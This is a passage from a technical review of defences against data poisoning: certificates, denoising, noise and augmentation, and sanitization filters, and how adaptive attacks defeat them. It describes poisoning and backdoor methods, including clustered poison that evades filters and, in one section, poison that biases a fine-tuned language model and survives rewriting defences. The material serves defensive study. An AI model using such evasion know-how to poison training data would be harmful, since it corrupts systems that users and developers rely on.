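Suppose the defender updates every month, trains each model on one month of data, and lets the latest 24 models vote. The result is 20 to 4. An attack that started within the last seven months can have affected at most seven models, even if the attacker wrote all the data from those months. If all seven switched from the winner to the runner-up, the winner would still lead 13 to 11, so the prediction is safe.

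Training each model on several months of data weakens the guarantee for duration, because one bad month then affects several models. With three months of data per model, a five-month attack can affect seven models, so the same vote is guaranteed to withstand only attacks of up to five months. The guarantee for earliness stays at seven months.

To test such defences, Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between February 2012 and December 2017. A model has to assign each headline to one of 41 news categories after training only on earlier months. The site published about 2,700 headlines a month, so seven months of poisoning could produce 19,000 false examples, or about a tenth of the data.

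A certificate that limits how long an attack lasts has the opposite weakness to one that limits the number of poisoned examples. Someone who plants one bad headline a month for three years inserts only 36 examples, few enough for bagging to handle, but could have affected all 24 of the models that vote. Including older models in the vote covers longer attacks, but those models were trained on less recent news. Most of the HuffPost categories were active in only some of the months, and a model trained before a category existed cannot predict it.

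The appropriate limit depends on what constrains the attacker. If each example requires a verified customer account, a limit on the number of poisoned examples makes sense. If accounts are free but the operator usually notices a campaign within weeks, a limit on the campaign's duration is more realistic.

### Attacks on the rest of the system

All these certificates assume that the defender runs the training, adds the randomness and counts the votes. Cinà and colleagues describe settings where this isn't true, such as when a company pays an outside firm to train its model. The firm could ignore the procedure and return a network with a backdoor. Some attackers put the backdoor in the training code instead of the data. A certificate that assumes the training procedure was followed would not cover either attack.

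Some attackers' aims also fall outside the guarantee. Cinà and colleagues include among these aims obtaining private information about a system, its users or its data. A certificate covers only the predicted label, so it does not limit what else a poisoned model reveals.

### A stable prediction can still be wrong

Even when a certificate covers the type of attack, the size of its radius is weak evidence of whether the data are clean. The defender calculates the radius from the data at hand, and if the poisoning already exceeds that radius, the certificate does not cover the clean dataset.

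Suppose bagging trains 1,000 models, each on a sample of 100 from 50,000 images. An attacker puts a trigger on 5,000 of the images and relabels them, so the average sample contains ten poisoned images. If that is enough for the models to learn the backdoor, all 1,000 may give the attacker's label to a test image with the trigger. The unanimous vote would then give this wrong label a certified radius of 338. The calculation is correct, because no change to 338 examples in the poisoned dataset would alter the prediction. But undoing the attack would take 5,000 changes, so the certificate does not show that clean data would have given the same label.

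Wang and Feizi make explicit that a certificate based on time covers only attacks within its time limit. If the data are clean, the radius is how long a future attack would have to last to change the prediction. If the data may already be poisoned, it is how long a past attack must have lasted to have changed it. Ruling out a longer attack requires other evidence, such as access logs or records of who submitted what.

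The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that no attacker caused. If the people who labelled the images all made the same mistake, every model learns it, and the vote for the wrong label may be overwhelming.

Researchers can calculate certified accuracy only because they know the true labels of their test images. A defender using the system sees only a predicted label and a radius, and can't work out from certified accuracy alone how often certified predictions are right. A score of 60% could mean that the system certified 60% of the inputs and got them all right, or that it certified 90% and got a third of those wrong. Defenders could distinguish these cases if researchers also reported the share of inputs that received a certificate.

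## Does training one model on perturbed data protect it without a certificate?

A defender who wants a certificate usually has to train a thousand models or more. Training a single model on data altered by noise or in some other way takes much less computation and often stops known attacks. But the proof behind the certificate is about the vote of many models, and little of it applies to a single model.

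### What one model inherits from the vote

A model trained on one noisy copy of the data is a random sample from the models that make up the vote. Suppose 90% of such models would label a test image correctly. By the Gaussian formula, an attack of total size σ can reduce that share to 61%. The certificate guarantees that the vote is still correct, but a defender who trains only one model has up to a 39% chance of getting one that mislabels the image. That upper limit approaches 50% as the attack's size nears the certified radius.

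The 61% is still a kind of guarantee, because a single random training run has at least a 61% chance of producing a model that classifies the image correctly. But the defender can't calculate the 61% without knowing the 90%, and measuring the 90% requires training many models.

The guarantee also assumes that each model trains on one fixed noisy copy of each image. Most training with noise draws fresh noise on every pass through the data, and averaging the copies of an image would recover the original, including any poison. By the formula, T fresh copies reveal as much as one copy with noise √T times smaller, so 80 passes with fresh noise of σ = 0.5 give no stronger a certificate than fixed noise of σ = 0.056. Fresh noise can still work in practice because a real network may not average the copies, but a proof has to allow for one that does.

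### Adding noise and taking it out again

Noise strong enough to mask poison also hides what the model needs to learn. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong and colleagues therefore add noise to the training images, then remove it before training the model. They remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones.

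A diffusion model takes input of the form √α·x + √(1−α)·noise, where x is the image, the noise has standard deviation 1, and α falls from near 1 towards 0 as the noise gets heavier. Dividing by √α gives the image plus noise with standard deviation √((1−α)/α). The defender picks the α that makes this standard deviation equal to σ, adds the noise to every training image, runs the diffusion model once on each, and trains a classifier on the outputs.

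The proof holds for any procedure that receives only the noisy data, so it still holds when denoising is the first step of the base learner. The defender must trust the diffusion model, because the proof treats it as fixed. Hong and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model. In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the defender has very few clean images, then enlarge that set and train a denoiser on it. They defend against a different kind of clean-label attack, which makes invisible changes to training images to ruin the model's overall accuracy.

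For the certified version, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models on separately noised and denoised copies of the training set. Training took 15 seconds per model on one graphics processor, or 1.7 days in total. Accuracy on clean test images ranged from 92% with the lightest noise to 58% with the heaviest. The certificate covers only changes to the training set within a given l2 norm, and does not cover a trigger on the test image. Even if all 10,000 models agree on a prediction, the certified radius is only about 3.2σ at a 0.1% chance of error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

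### The single-run tests

Hong and colleagues then dropped the vote, trained a single model on denoised data, and tested seven clean-label attacks. Three, Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, are forms of feature collision aimed at defenders who fine-tune a pre-trained network. A fourth, Witches' Brew, uses *gradient matching* to attack networks trained from scratch. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters, and the attacker adjusts the poisoned images until their gradients align with the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. The other three are backdoor attacks, of which Sleeper Agent was the strongest.

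Each attack ran 100 times with different targets. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, changing each colour value by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps or each image by a roughly comparable amount in the l2 norm.

Light noise was enough to protect fine-tuned networks. At σ = 0.1, the success rate of Bullseye Polytope fell from 100% to zero and that of Poison Frogs from 69% to zero, while accuracy fell only from about 93.5% to 93.3%. These figures are for the limit in brightness steps and an attacker who knew the network. The two backdoor attacks on fine-tuning succeeded at most 7% of the time even without the defence, so they were a weak test of it.

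Training from scratch was harder to protect. The table shows results in percent for an attacker who knew the network's architecture.

| | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 92 | 84–87 | 72–73 | 46–47 |
| Witches' Brew success, brightness limit | 65 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Witches' Brew success, l2 limit | 71 | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| Sleeper Agent success, brightness limit | 35 | 17 | 8 | 10 |
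| Sleeper Agent success, l2 limit | 41 | 67 | 20 | 13 |

The paper's abstract reports attack success of 0–16% with a negligible loss of accuracy, but the two results hold together only for fine-tuning. When models were trained from scratch, σ = 0.1 lowered accuracy by at least five points, and Witches' Brew still succeeded more than half the time under the l2 limit. Under the same limit, Sleeper Agent succeeded more often with the defence than without it. Reducing every attack's success rate to 20% required σ = 0.25, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

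Adding more noise than that did not help, and the poison may have caused few of the attack successes that remain at σ = 0.5. A network that misclassifies 53% of images, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong labels, will predict the attacker's chosen label about 6% of the time by chance.

The noise level that works also depends on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time at σ = 0.1 when the attacker knew the network. Raising σ to 0.25 cut its success rate to 10–15%.

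### Protection far outside the certified radius

The proof accounts for none of this protection. An attacker who uses the full 16 brightness steps on 500 images changes the training set by an l2 norm of about 78, while a unanimous vote of 10,000 models at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of 0.8. Hong and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering 2 steps against the attackers' 16, which makes the gap look much smaller. They seem to apply the radius to each image separately, but their own definition counts the changes to all images together.

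They stress that the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under practical attacks is large for poisoning. When a defender uses denoising against altered test images, the best practical attacks bring accuracy to within a few points of the certified minimum. In their poisoning tests, attacks failed even at sizes where nothing could be certified. They suggest that either current attacks are far from the worst possible, or the certificate is loose and better analysis could tighten it.

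The first explanation is easy to believe, because Hong and colleagues ran the attacks in their original configurations, apart from the size limits, so none of the attackers had planned for denoising. The second explanation is more limited. Weber and colleagues proved that the Gaussian bound is the best possible from vote shares alone, so a tighter one would have to use some fact about how real networks learn.

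One of their suggestions for recovering accuracy probably breaks the certificate. They first train the network for 10 passes on the raw, possibly poisoned images, then for 30 on the denoised ones. They argue that the guarantee survives because it holds however the model is trained. But the proof requires that training use only the noisy data, and the first 10 passes expose the network to any poison without noise to mask it. Those passes raised accuracy by about one point at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, so a defender who wants the certificate loses little by skipping them.

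Starting from a network pre-trained on a trusted outside dataset avoids this problem. With a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, accuracy in the Witches' Brew test at σ = 0.25 rose from 72% to 79%, and the attack never succeeded. The same network did not improve accuracy in the Sleeper Agent test.

### Perturbing the gradients

Other researchers had tried to reduce the effect of poisoning in a single training run before anyone used diffusion models to do it. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) perturbed the gradients instead of the data. They had noticed that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, so their defence caps the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. This technique comes from differential privacy, but they used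 it at settings too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

This worked against a single poisoned example. On a dataset of customer purchases, capping the gradients reduced the attack's success from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, capping the gradients and adding noise reduced the attack's success from 50% to 21%, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

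Capping gradients alone did little against attackers who could use several poisoned examples, because several short gradients that point the same way add up to a long one. On the purchase data, such attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time at every cap, though the attacker needed about five poisoned examples instead of one. Adding enough noise to scatter the gradients cut the success rate to 7%, but it also cut the model's accuracy by three quarters. Neither capping nor noise helped against the attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, which aims to lower overall accuracy.

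### Mixing and cutting images

Data augmentation means altering training images at random so that a model generalizes better, and many practitioners already use it. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested on CIFAR-10 whether several augmentation methods also defeat poisoning. *Mixup* blends two images and their labels. *CutMix* pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. *Cutout* blanks out a rectangle.

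For the backdoor test, they put a four-by-four-pixel patch on every training image of one class. The attack always succeeded against an undefended network and against one trained with mixup, but only 36% of the time against one trained with CutMix. CutMix often cuts the patch apart, whereas mixup leaves it visible in the blended image. CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%, because the undefended network relied on the patch to recognize that class. *DP-InstaHide* (2021), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reported a larger effect, with CutMix reducing the attack's success rate from 98% to 14% in the harshest backdoor test.

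The defences worked less well against Witches' Brew when the attacker prepared for them. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs without a defence and 45% with mixup, but success rose to 72% when the attacker prepared the poison on a network that was itself trained with mixup. The strongest defence made four versions of each image with cutout and trained on the one with the highest error. This cut the attack's success rate to 5%, or 20% when the attacker prepared for it, but accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. The phrase "without an accuracy tradeoff" in the paper's title therefore applies to the milder methods, which a prepared attacker could mostly overcome.

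### Training on home-made poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replaced random perturbations with deliberate ones. During training, their method splits each small batch of images in two. It picks wrong labels for one part, as an attacker would for targets, and runs a short poisoning attack that perturbs the other part to make the network predict those labels. It then trains the network on both parts with their original labels. Because the poison is repeatedly remade for the network's current state, the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite it.

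When the defender turned three quarters of each training batch into poison, gradient matching's success rate fell from 90% to zero. Bullseye Polytope's fell from 80% to zero against a fine-tuned network, and from 100% to 10% in the harder case where the defender retrains only the last layer. The attackers knew about the defence and, where possible, prepared their poison on a network trained with it. Training against gradient matching also protected against several other attacks, so the defender didn't need to guess the exact method.

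The simulated poison used in training did have to resemble real poison in one important respect. In a backdoor test, training networks on images with random patches of noise cut the success rate of a noisy checkerboard trigger from 70% to 30%, but that of a small Firefox logo only from 80% to 66%. Using patches copied from other training images, which amounts to CutMix, reduced both rates to about 26%.

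In one of the researchers' comparisons, random noise lowered the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack only from 100% to 90% when just the last layer was retrained. Two simple filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, stopped the same attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy, though the researchers had supplied the filters with the exact number of poisoned images.

### Friendly noise

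Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, tried to perturb each image as much as possible without hurting the classifier. After five passes of training, their program finds a fixed perturbation ε for each image x by minimizing

KL(f(x+ε) ‖ f(x)) − λ‖ε‖,

where f gives the network's predicted probabilities and no colour value may change by more than 16 brightness steps. The first term keeps the predictions the same, and the second rewards a larger perturbation. The program then adds this "friendly" noise to the image for the rest of training, plus fresh random noise of similar size at every step.

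The idea is that a small further change to a gradient-matching poison image alters its gradient, which then no longer matches the one the attacker needs. In the tests, gradient matching's success rate fell from 75% to zero, while the model's accuracy dropped by two points. Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 83% to 22% in one set of experiments. Bullseye Polytope's fell from 100% to 35%, again with just the last layer retrained, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 79%.

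The friendly noise may not be needed. In a separate test against gradient matching, uniform random noise of twice the size, with no friendly noise, also stopped every attack and gave 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the full method. With other types of random noise, accuracy was about two points lower. These results come from 20 poisoned datasets, and zero successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 14%.

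Poison only has to work on average across noise patterns, and an attacker can estimate that average from a sample. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't prepare for random noise, because even the simplest kind has 2ᵖ possible patterns for p pixels. When they used sampled noise to prepare the Sleeper Agent attack, its success against the defence rose from 22% to 31%. They call the attack unsuccessful because the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. The difference could be chance, but a test this noisy can't rule out a real improvement.

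### Which perturbation works best?

Hong and colleagues compared several of these defences on CIFAR-10 under the same attacks. They used light denoising (σ = 0.1) and tested ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a network for altered test images, instead of the version that trains on poison. The table gives attack success in percent, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.

| | Bullseye Polytope | Witches' Brew | Sleeper Agent |
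|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising | 0 (94) | 9 (87) | 17 (86) |
| Friendly noise | 10 (90) | 8 (88) | 14 (87) |
| Gradient capping and noise | 7 (94) | 4 (76) | 5 (75) |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 96 (90) | 2 (67) | 6 (69) |

Denoising was clearly best against Bullseye Polytope. On the other two attacks, friendly noise did at least as well on both measures, so the paper's claim that denoising is by far the most effective existing defence is overstated. Denoising's practical advantage is that the defender cleans the data once, before training, and can then train any model in the usual way.

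A more recent comparison suggests that the choice of perturbation may matter less than it seems. In *PUREVQ-GAN*, Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) tested defences against gradient matching, Bullseye Polytope and a newer clean-label backdoor called Narcissus. Each attack succeeded about 45% of the time against an undefended network. Friendly noise reduced this to 0–8%, and a diffusion-based cleaner reduced it to 0–2%. Saving the images as JPEG files also reduced it to 0–2%, with accuracy of 90–93%.

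Their own method rebuilds each image from a dictionary of 512 learned codes. It did about as well against the attacks as the diffusion-based cleaner, with accuracy of 91–95%, and took one pass per image instead of hundreds. They also worked on the diffusion cleaner, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the JPEG result does not make either method look good.

If ordinary image compression defeats an attack, the poison must depend on fine detail that almost any processing destroys. The tests are then stronger evidence that these particular poisons are fragile than that the defences are strong. Branch and colleagues did not test poison designed to survive compression. The set of attacks also keeps growing. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) test a poison-filtering method against three variants of Wicked Oddities, another clean-label backdoor, which neither Branch and colleagues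 nor Hong and colleagues tried.

### Poisoning a model trained for test-time smoothing

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) studies networks trained on noisy images for the test-time smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, whose certificates cover only changes to the test image. It does not test smoothing as a defence against poisoning, as its title suggests.

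Training with noise protected these networks against poison made for ordinary training. On one CIFAR-10 class, such poison cut a normally trained network's accuracy from 93% to 0.4%. The accuracy of a network trained with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

Mehra and colleagues then designed poison for the noisy training itself. The attacker alters training images from one class by at most 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about 8 steps out of 255, and leaves their labels correct. To choose the alterations, the attacker solves two nested problems. The inner one trains a network with noise on the poisoned data, and the outer one adjusts the poison to shrink the average certified radius of that class. Vote counts change in jumps and give the attacker no gradient to follow, so the attack uses the network's average predicted probabilities instead.

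The table shows the effect on images of ships in CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy here is the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius above zero, and misclassified images count as having a radius of zero. *MACER* trains by directly maximizing certified radii, and *SmoothAdv* trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. The attacker prepared separate poison for each method.

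| Training method | Average radius, clean → poisoned | Certified accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 → 0.06 | 86% → 27% |
| MACER | 0.59 → 0.38 | 84% → 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 → 0.27 | 79% → 56% |

As a control, the researchers overlaid faint watermarks within the same size limit. These reduced the average radius under Gaussian noise only to 0.47. Poison made for one training method also shrank the radii of networks trained with the other methods.

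In a simple case, each example is a single number, the two classes are equally common, and the defender fits a line by least squares. The boundary then falls at the average of all the training examples. If the attacker shifts every training example of one class by ε, away from the other class, the average moves by ε/2 in the same direction. The boundary is now closer to the unshifted test examples of that class, so their certified radii shrink. Something similar happened in the neural networks, where the average change needed to fool the smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 fell from an l2 norm of 1.75 to 0.13.

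The poisoned network's certificates stayed valid, since the network is easier to fool and a radius of 0.06 correctly describes that. A defender with clean test images would probably notice the problem, because certified accuracy on ships had dropped to 27%. The attack also does not contradict the certificates against poisoning, which come from a vote over many training runs and cover only changes within their radius. But it does show that training one network on noisy images is not a general protection against poison, because the same noise that made ordinary poison harmless failed against an attacker who had planned for it.

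## Why do defences built around known attacks fail against new ones?

Adding noise during training protected networks from ordinary poison but not from the poison that Mehra and colleagues designed to defeat this defence. Many other defences have failed in the same way. Their designers tested them against existing attacks, but an attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack.

Some notation makes the gap precise. Let D(a, d) be the damage that attack a does to a model protected by defence d. A test on a set T of known attacks measures the largest value of D(a, d) for the attacks in T. Security depends on the largest value for any attack that the attacker could carry out, a much bigger set A that includes T. Since T is part of A,

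max over T of D(a, d) ≤ max over A of D(a, d).

Testing a defence against known attacks gives a lower limit on the worst possible damage, while a certificate gives an upper limit that holds for every attack in its threat model. Designers can unintentionally widen the gap between measured damage and worst possible damage by adjusting a defence until it stops every tested attack. The measured damage then falls to almost nothing, but the worst possible damage may hardly change, much as a model's error on its training data can fall while its error on new data stays high.

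### Poison that hides in a crowd

Many defences filter the data before training, which researchers call data sanitization. The reasoning, as Cinà and colleagues describe it, is that poison must differ from the clean data to change the model, so it should show up as outliers. That is true of the poison as a group, but each poisoned example may look normal on its own.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. In the main experiment, the defender trained a linear spam classifier on 4,137 emails from the company Enron, each represented by its counts of 5,116 words. The attacker could add 3% more, or about 124 emails. Each filter used a different score for an email, based on its distance from the centre of its class, that distance measured along the line joining the two class centres, its distance from its fifth-nearest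 neighbour, how badly it fitted the main patterns in the data, or how badly a classifier trained on all the data predicted its label. Each filter removed the 5% of each class with the most unusual scores, which came to about 210 emails, more than the attacker had added.

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, so a designer who tested only those would have thought the filters worked. Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to evade the filters. With 3% poisoned data, these raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%, and on film reviews from 12% to 29%. A year earlier, Steinhardt and colleagues had reached 23% error on the film reviews against similar filters, so their test had understated what 3% poisoned data could do.

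The attacks work by placing many poisoned emails close together. An isolated poisoned email is far from its neighbours, but in a tight cluster each one's fifth-nearest neighbour is another poisoned email a tiny distance away. Clustering also helps against the two filters that depend on patterns or predictions learned from the data. A large enough group becomes one of the patterns, and fitting it reduces the classifier's training loss more than fitting an isolated email would.

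Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class linear classifiers like this one, copies of just two distinct poison points, one in each class, can produce any model that a spread-out set of poison can. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that the region they allow has no dents or holes. Removing duplicates is not much of a defence, since the copies need not be exactly identical.

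Clustering poisoned points does not get them past a filter that measures distance from the centre of a class, because 3% of the data can't move the centre far. Against this filter, the attacker searches for the most damaging points that fall within its threshold. The defender could tighten the threshold, but that would remove more genuine emails, because they vary a lot.

Koh and colleagues also found that strengthening regularization, a standard precaution that penalizes large coefficients, can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning, even though it limits the effect of any single training example. The more strongly regularized model is less able to fit the few poisoned points. In this kind of classifier, a point stops influencing the boundary once the model fits it comfortably, so poisoned points that the model never fits continue to shift the boundary.

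The experiment favours the attacker in some ways. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The poisoned emails were word counts that did not have to form sentences, so a person reading them might have spotted them. The two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, were harder to attack than the text tasks. The error bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues had indicated this difference in advance, which failed attacks alone could not have done reliably.

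### Poison without the expected trait

Defences for neural networks that were built around known attacks also failed against new ones. Early clean-label attacks used feature collision, which leaves a poisoned image far from others with the same label in the network's internal representation, so designers built filters to find such images.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a gradient-matching attack that does not need the collision. The attack's poisoned images are spread through the network's feature space much as clean ones are. To see what an outlier filter could still find, the researchers poisoned 2,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and averaged the results of six runs.

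| | 500 images removed | 1,000 images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images removed by the filter | 248 | 467 |
| Poisoned images removed by random choice | 200 | 400 |

These figures are consistent with a filter that examined only the poisoned class, where 2,000 of the 5,000 images were poisoned. The filter did slightly better than chance, but that would not have helped the defender much, because more than 1,500 poisoned images remained after the heavier filtering. In other tests of the same attack, 500 poisoned images were enough for it to succeed 90% of the time.

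Outlier filters are still useful against some attacks. Two of them completely stopped Bullseye Polytope, a form of feature collision. They work on poison that has the trait they measure, and the attacker decides whether the poison has it.

*Witches' Brew* also shows how a test can mislead if the attacker doesn't adapt. Most people who train image classifiers shift and flip the images at random to improve accuracy. Poison prepared without accounting for these changes succeeded 100% of the time when training left them out and 33% of the time when training used them. Someone testing defences could have reported that the random changes block two thirds of attacks. When Geiping and colleagues accounted for the changes while preparing the poison, the success rate rose to 91%. These rates come from only ten choices of target, with eight trained networks for each, but the difference is too large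 to be noise.

They found only one existing defence that partly worked, which was to add noise to the gradients, as in differentially private training. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% this way lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. An attacker who knew the noise level could also prepare for it and recover some of the lost success.

### When the filter removes the wrong data

An attacker can sometimes get past a defence without knowing what it is. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as loan interest rates or house prices. Their attacker targets an unprotected model and tries to do damage while keeping the poison close to genuine data. A setting, α, controls the balance between these goals. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α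 = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden.

They ran this attack against three defences called TRIM, Huber and SEVER. TRIM, the easiest to follow, fits a line to part of the data, keeps the points closest to the line, refits, and repeats. This works if the poison lies far from the line. If the genuine data are noisy and the poison lies fairly close, TRIM throws away genuine points and keeps the poison. In one simple example from the paper, it rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, and the resulting line was further from the truth than a line fitted with no defence.

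A defence's gain is the percentage by which it reduces the model's error compared with no defence. If the error is 0.10 without a defence and 0.12 with one, the gain is −20%. At α = 0.1, most of the defences had negative gains. Even against the undisguised attack at α = 1, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and increased the error at higher shares. Results were similar for linear models and neural networks.

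Disguised poison does less damage. The undefended model's error fell as α fell, so a negative gain at α = 0.1 is a percentage of a smaller error than at higher values of α. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers can make up for weaker poison by using more of it. Their example is training data from sensors, where one software flaw can expose thousands of identical devices. The argument is plausible for sensors but less so for data that people submit one item at a time.

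Most of the defences reviewed in the BayesClean paper also require the defender to know what fraction of the data is poisoned, which defenders seldom do. An estimate that is too high discards good data, and one that is too low leaves poison in. BayesClean, the paper's own defence, does not need this estimate. It fits a model that gives an uncertainty range for each prediction, then rejects points according to where they fall in that range. It did better than earlier defences when the poison was both well disguised and plentiful. But the paper's attacker does not know which defence is in use, so the result does not show how BayesClean would do against one who does.

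### Old triggers and default settings

A defence can also fail because its designers tested it on too narrow a range of attacks. When Cinà and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, filtering had been tried against most kinds of poisoning, but no filter had yet stopped backdoors with meaningful triggers, such as a smile or a pair of sunglasses, or with triggers the attacker had optimized.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers had evaluated 183 backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. The most common test attacks were still simple ones from 2017, which stamp a patch on the image or blend a fixed pattern into it. The newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. Only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of how well the attack was hidden.

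About 58% of the papers considered an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never consider such attacks, but this is inconsistent with their own count. The 42% of papers that didn't consider one is still a lot, because attackers can design an attack after seeing the defence.

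They also reran 15 defences against five attacks, using the settings in each defence's published code. The table shows some of their averages, in percent, for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Defence | When it acts | Accuracy, no poison | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | after training | 82 | 67 | 99 |
| Spectral signatures | during training | 69 | 41 | 95 |
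| PDB | during training | 72 | 34 | 21 |
| NAD | after training | 68 | 32 | 25 |
| I-BAU | after training | 40 | 25 | 26 |
| Metasift | before training | 13 | 8 | 68 |

Defences that kept the most accuracy tended to leave the backdoor working, and the lowest attack success at 0.5% poison came from a model that had almost stopped working as a classifier. PDB and NAD were the best compromises. They cut the success of simple triggers to 1% or less, but a clean-label attack called Narcissus got past them. The defences that did stop Narcissus mostly did so by reducing accuracy to single digits. (The last column leaves Narcissus out. It poisons only one class, and one class is just 1% of this dataset.)

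Metasift's performance depended heavily on the dataset. On ImageNet it was the only defence that worked, with accuracy of about 71% and attack success below 1%. On CIFAR-100, with the same default settings, it ruined the model.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably understated how well several defences work, because they didn't tune them. But it is hard to see how a defender would tune them in practice. Designers usually find good settings by trying values on data they have poisoned themselves, so tuning on a patch trigger produces settings that suit patch triggers. Few papers explain how to choose settings when the attack is unknown.

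A defence that stops a difficult attack can still fail against an easy one. One defence, which clusters the training data, let the original 2017 patch attack succeed 94% of the time on CIFAR-100.

### Poison that survived rewriting

Defences for language models have run into the same problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison that makes a language model favour a chosen person, country or religion. The poison survived eleven defences that work on the training data, including one that had another model rewrite every response in the dataset.

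Two simpler defences, one that looked for unusual word frequencies and one that had a language model review the samples, each removed every poisoned sample from a known backdoor dataset that used an older attack. On the new attack, no version of either removed more than 6% of the poisoned samples, even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked. They flagged clean data at about the same rate.

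Draganov and colleagues call the effect of even the strongest defences marginal, which is a little too pessimistic. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and asked it in 50 ways to name its favourite in the relevant category. For three of the four targets, it named the attacker's choice 44% to 60% of the time after the rewriting, compared with 50% to 80% after a control that removed samples at random. For the fourth, the rate fell from 33% to 8%. In a smaller model, a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison cut the rate for one of the four targets to zero, although few defenders would have such examples.

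This is strong evidence against relying on filters, but it has little bearing on certificates. In most of the experiments the attacker poisoned the entire dataset, which a certificate for a limited number of altered items cannot cover. A backdoor version poisoned half the data, and at that level bagging cannot certify anything, even when each model trains on a single example. Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned samples, so a defender who can limit any one source to a small share would have some protection against this attack.

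### What adaptive testing can establish

The designers of a defence can narrow the gap by attacking it themselves with full knowledge of how it works, so that the set T includes attacks made for that defence. Some defences have done well in such tests. For instance, training on poison made by the defender reduced the success of gradient matching to zero, even when attackers knew about the defence.

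A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence for a defence if the attack itself was weak. Koh and colleagues compared two of their own methods on the Enron data. One took 286 minutes, using a graphics processor, to find poison that raised the error to 17%. The other took 27 seconds without one. A tester who had only the slower method and stopped after an hour would have reported a lower worst-case error for the same defence. Designers also have an incentive not to try too hard to break their own defence.

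Chance can also mislead testers. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack's success varied widely for more than half of the defences. They recommend repeating runs, testing against an adaptive attacker, tuning all compared defences with equal effort, and reporting how each defence affects an unattacked model.

Published attacks can also look stronger than they would be in practice. Cinà and colleagues point out that some targeted attacks, including *Witches' Brew*, are tested on the exact image they were prepared for. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a real object can't know the lighting or angle in advance, and the attack may fail when they change. A defence that fails against such an attack in the laboratory may therefore still be useful.

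The best argument for empirical defences is that they often keep more accuracy than certified ones. CutMix raised accuracy on clean images while weakening a backdoor, whereas heavy label noise left certified accuracy low even on the easy task of telling 1s from 7s. A company whose filter faces careless spammers every day and a skilled poisoner perhaps once in several years might reasonably choose accuracy over a guarantee. But not every empirical defence has this advantage, as I-BAU and the gradient noise in *Witches' Brew* show.

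### Smoothing has settings too

Smoothing only partly avoids the problem. Its proof holds for every attack strategy within the threat model, but the defender still has to choose a noise level or a sample size, and the right choice depends on how much tampering to expect.

In the label-flipping tests on the digits 1 and 7, the least noisy classifier did best against a single false label and the noisiest did best against 2,000. In either case, choosing the other of these two classifiers would lower certified accuracy by more than 20 points.

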